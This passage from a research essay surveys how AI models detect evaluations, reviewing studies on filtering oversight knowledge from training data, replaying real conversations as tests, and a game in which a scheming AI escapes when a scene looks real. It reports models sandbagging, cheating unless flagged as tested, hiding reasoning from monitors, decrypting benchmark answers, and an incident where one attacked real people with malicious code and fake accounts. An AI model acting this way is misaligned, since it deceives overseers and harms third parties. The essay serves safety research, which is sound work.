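Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested a similar filter at Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which reduced the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. For example, if guessing scored 25% and the unfiltered model 55%, the filtered model would score 45%. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, as earlier filters did, and finds that filtering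 can work despite mistakes in the labels if the developer trains with enough computing power.

These results are among the best evidence that a developer can keep a language model ignorant of a chosen subject. However, three findings in *Deep Ignorance* make it doubtful that the results extend to knowledge of oversight.

A filtered model can use the missing knowledge once someone supplies it. When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the model was trained further and then questioned with the abstract in the prompt. The server AI reads company documents every day, and a single page on the monitoring policy could supply the knowledge that was filtered out. The developer would have to keep such pages away from the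 AI for as long as it was in use.

Adding false documents to the training data worked no better than filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and added the results to the last phase of training. This often increased the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit the format of the questions, and that the unconnected falsehoods did not form a coherent false belief. Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so the result does not rule out Evans's proposal, but it suggests that instilling false beliefs on a large scale takes more than rewriting documents one by one.

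Filtering may also work only for some kinds of knowledge. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. A developer could therefore probably filter out the exact design of a monitoring system. The general idea that people test and watch AI systems would probably be harder to remove, because it appears in novels, news reports and product reviews, and anyone who knows that companies test their products could guess it.

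### Filtering out text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct experiment, which removed text about AI itself from the training data of models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. It tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. The filter targeted general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It removed about 9% of the main training data but left some basic knowledge about AI.

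Two other models read the unfiltered data plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved, and the other's described systems that behaved well in difficult situations. The researchers then gave every model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one. Some scenarios came from articles and had matching invented documents in the training data, while the others came from a textbook and had none. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

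| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding examples of good behavior helped much more. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The best-behaved model was therefore trained on more text about deception than the filtered one, the opposite of a policy of ignorance. After further training to turn it into an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, this model still chose the misaligned action in only 9% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

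This experiment provides little evidence about whether ignorance prevents deception. Its main scores combine deception with flattery, power-seeking and other topics. The scenarios also supply much of the knowledge that the filter removed. In one, the misaligned option is to build a successor that shares the AI's own goals and make it look aligned to evaluators, so a model can choose this option without having heard of evaluators before. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice, so its score may reflect confusion as much as any preference.

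Tice and colleagues chose simple questions because models of this size cannot carry out complicated deception. They think filtering might still be worthwhile for some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when somebody is watching. They did not test this. O'Brien, who worked on both filtering studies, later described the benefit of removing almost all discussion of AI as modest. He also pointed out that future models will be trained on detailed post-mortems of incidents involving earlier models unless developers filter their data.

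OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment in March 2026 with a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The company added 230,000 of the invented documents between the model's initial training and its reasoning training, but did not filter anything. The documents changed the model's answers to the original scenarios in the expected direction, though by less than in the smaller models. In more realistic tests, where the model acted as an agent, its results were about the same on average whether the documents described good behaviour, described bad behaviour or were left out.

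OpenAI warns that such documents might raise a model's scores by making it better at noticing evaluations, without improving its behavior, and leaves measuring this to future work. Filtering could instead lower scores, because a model that had read nothing about AI tests might notice them less often and so misbehave in more of them. A developer could mistake this for worse alignment.

No published study appears to have filtered text about AI or alignment out of a model's training data and then measured the model's situational awareness or its ability to deceive its overseers. The proposal to delete alignment forums and machine-learning papers from training data therefore rests on an analogy with biology. To test it, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about evaluations and monitoring. They would have to measure both how well each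 model distinguishes tests from real use and how often it misbehaves, because good behaviour alone would not show whether the filter had worked.

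## How well current models tell tests from real use

The theorems about hidden tests describe an AI that cannot tell a test from real use, or that gets only clues which also turn up in tests. Researchers have used three measures to check how well current models fit this description:

- **Detection.** They show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use.
- **Voiced suspicion.** They read the reasoning a model writes while it works and count how often it mentions that it may be in a test.
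- **Effect on behaviour.** They make a task look more or less like a test and see whether the model acts differently.

One model can score high on one measure of test awareness and low on another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through simulated hacking challenges in which it could attack people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time.

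### Weakly related traits

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared these measures across 37 models that anyone can download, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For detection, each model classified 500 chat transcripts. Its score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07.

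Much of this ability depended on the prompts' format. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which a test could look like a casual chat and a real request could look like a benchmark question. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma2-9B-Instruct's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Gemma2-9B-Instruct recognised nearly all the tests that looked like benchmarks, but also mistook nearly all the real requests in that format for tests. A developer could fool such a model by changing the format of the tests.

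Simple linear probes on the models' activations separated tests from real use with a score above 0.98, even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. A model that fails a detection test may therefore still contain the information needed to pass, and further training might teach it to use that information.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings to measure the effect on behaviour. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Signs that a situation isn't real can therefore make a model more or less careful, depending on whether they suggest that its response will be graded.

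Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant, a correlation of −0.79 between detecting tests and resisting the influence of framing. Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits, and that no single score shows how safe a model will be in real use. The models they tested were far weaker than the best current ones, so the detection scores are weak evidence of what a leading model can do.

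### What models do with a suspicion

In March 2026, OpenAI traced how its o3 model's suspicion of being tested grew during training meant to make it more capable. The model voiced this suspicion in 2% of alignment-test samples at first and 20.6% later, although the training contained no alignment tests. In many of those tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed about as high as before. OpenAI studied a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario does not mention.

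How much the model reasoned about evaluation depended on its incentives. In one test, this reasoning increased during training when the model learned that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The reasoning did not increase in a version where a score below the threshold would block deployment.

Other researchers have directly changed how much a model suspects it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that said the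 task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one unusually obvious trap, but a model that behaves well because somebody might be checking would be expected to show this pattern.

A model can also misjudge what a test rewards. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models acted when they met warnings or restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

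This complicates the testing game, in which the AI knows which action counts as a failure. If the server AI thinks the developer is testing its hacking skill, it may use the password to do well, even though it doesn't want to escape. A failed test is then weaker evidence of misalignment than the theorems assume. Recognising a test can also spoil it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

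### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared these rates with the new model's behaviour after release. The study covered several GPT-5 series models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

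They measured awareness only on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or as real traffic, while monitors looked for voiced suspicion and metagaming in the reasoning. All three rates in the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which gives the upper limits in the last column:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use | Replays, at most |
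|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 14% |
| Model voices suspicion of an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | 0.05% |
| Model engages in metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% | 0.3% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic often came from users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

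Chen and colleagues' game illustrates what these rates could mean. Suppose a misaligned AI values escape as much as it dislikes honest work, and its only clue is whether the detector would classify the scene as a test. If the developer uses traditional tests, the AI's best strategy is to report the password when a scene looks like a test and use it otherwise. It passes ten tests at least 89% of the time, and then uses the password in about 95% of real tasks. If the developer tests it with replays instead, it passes ten of them at most about 0.1% of the time.

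However, the detector had to separate tests from real traffic, not replayed conversations from the originals. An AI that looked for signs of a replay might do better, perhaps by detecting that an older model had written the earlier replies.

Williams and colleagues came closer to testing this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent. An agent's tools can change files and contact other machines, so running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, and it had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original session, the matching version of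 the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a stronger judge might still detect the difference.

A replay can also mispredict behaviour even when the model doesn't notice that it is being tested. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 cases, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between their test setup and the real system.

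Failures that depend on rare opportunities are harder to detect. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. An AI that misbehaves only when an opportunity is unusual and unmistakably real would probably behave well in every replay.

### Suspicion and discrimination

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't by itself show that hidden tests no longer work, because the model may suspect a test just as often in real use, in which case its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart.

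The table compares three invented AIs in Chen and colleagues' game. Each values escape as much as it dislikes honest work, faces ten tests, and has no clue except its own suspicion:

| Suspects a test, in tests | Suspects a test, in real use | Passes all ten tests | Reports the password in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 0.04% | 45% |
| 96% | 0.1% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.04% | 45% |

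The developer usually catches both an AI that suspects a test everywhere and one that hardly ever does. Either would also behave better in real use than an AI that knew it was not being tested (the disciplining effect). The dangerous AI is one that stops suspecting a test when the task is real. Igor Ivanov, an AI researcher who builds tests for scheming, similarly argues in a forum discussion that models must not be able to tell tests from real use, and that it is acceptable if they also suspect tests in real use as a result.

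AISI's figure comes from a test before release, so it doesn't show which row of the table Mythos 5.2 resembles. GPT-5.2 looks more like the dangerous case, since it voiced suspicion at least 67 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. But it voiced no suspicion in most of those tests, so an AI that misbehaved whenever it had no suspicion would still fail many of them. In its March study, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, and the model showed no sign of knowing it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. That is mildly reassuring, because a patient schemer most needs proof that it is in real use.

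A model can also consider that it is being tested without thinking it likely. Suppose the server AI would gain 9 by escaping and lose 1 by being caught in a test. It will use the password unless it thinks the chance of a test is at least 90%. Counting how often a model mentions tests does not show whether its estimate reaches any such threshold.

Models may also suspect a test without saying so. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found voiced suspicion in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may just write its suspicions down less often. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's study, adds that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra also solved mathematics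 problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about six.

Anthropic therefore also looks inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript and a judge scored the result. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results.

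### Real and simulated at once

The theorems also assume that an AI's belief about whether it is in a test or in real use follows the evidence. An incident in July 2026 gave AISI reason to doubt this. Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a practice network but attacked real people outside it, whom it called "personas" in its reasoning. It submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

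Järviniemi and colleagues reran the situation with simulated tools and added statements to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

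They then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The models often described services such as the code-sharing site GitHub as real in one part of a transcript and as simulated in another. Mythos 5, for example, took a valid security certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub in one excerpt, but dismissed the certificate as part of the simulation in another. Most of the models called the services real more often than simulated. The exception, GPT-6 Astra, stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were made up.

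When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the models whether the maintainer in the original incident was real, they looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect the motive was to complete the task.

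An AI that reasons like this has no stable estimate of how likely it is to be in a test, and showing it more evidence may not change what it does. In the testing game, a schemer that mistakes real use for a test behaves well because it fears exposure, but Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a test and attacked them. The term "evaluation awareness" covers both the belief that someone is checking the AI's alignment and the separate belief that nobody can get hurt.

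Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the study's scenarios. Among later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But these two models also suspected an alignment test much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the later models are better aligned or only better at recognising the test.

### Attempts to lower awareness

Realistic tests have worked best so far. OpenAI's replays are one example, and Ivanov also reports making tests for scheming that models could not distinguish from real usage data. But a test realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for the next. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its reconstruction of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

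Researchers can also change a model's internal representation of being in a test. Nayan and colleagues pushed activations in several layers along directions associated with tests, which changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, while random pushes did not. So the representation affects behaviour, and suppressing it during a test could expose a model that is only pretending to behave well. Hobbhahn's results suggest that such a model would then look worse.

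Suppression has drawbacks, however. The developer is testing an altered model, so any difference in its behaviour could come from the alteration itself. The developer also has to know whether the method leaves the model mistaken about the test or merely unaware of it. If the developer also suppressed the model's suspicion that it is being tested during real use, a scheming model would lose its reason to behave well there.

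Training a model to stop reasoning about tests is even riskier. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes of its activations, may teach it to avoid detection. In an OpenAI test that gives a model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of capability training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the test.

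Developers may have little room to reduce a model's awareness of its situation outside tests. A coding agent works better when it can see the whole project, its history and what the user wants, but this context also helps it work out whether it is in a test or real use. Developers therefore have strong reasons to supply the context, except in a few jobs such as blind reviews, where the reviewer should not know whose work it is judging. This argument is convincing for knowledge the job requires, but less so for unnecessary clues, such as a label that appears only on live servers, which a developer could remove or copy into the tests.

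Anthropic accepts that its models will sometimes recognise tests. As cheema notes, Anthropic's published guidance for Claude asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If the guidance worked, hiding tests would matter much less, but Fable 5.2's response to one added line suggests that it does not fully work yet.

Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real use look more like a safety test. A schemer that waits for proof of real use would then find such proof less often, and the developer would not have to make every test realistic. They offer this as an untested idea for discussion. The July incident suggests a risk in this approach, because a model that is less sure the people it deals with are real may also take less care not to harm them. The imitation would have to make the AI think somebody is checking its conduct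 without making it think the consequences are imaginary.
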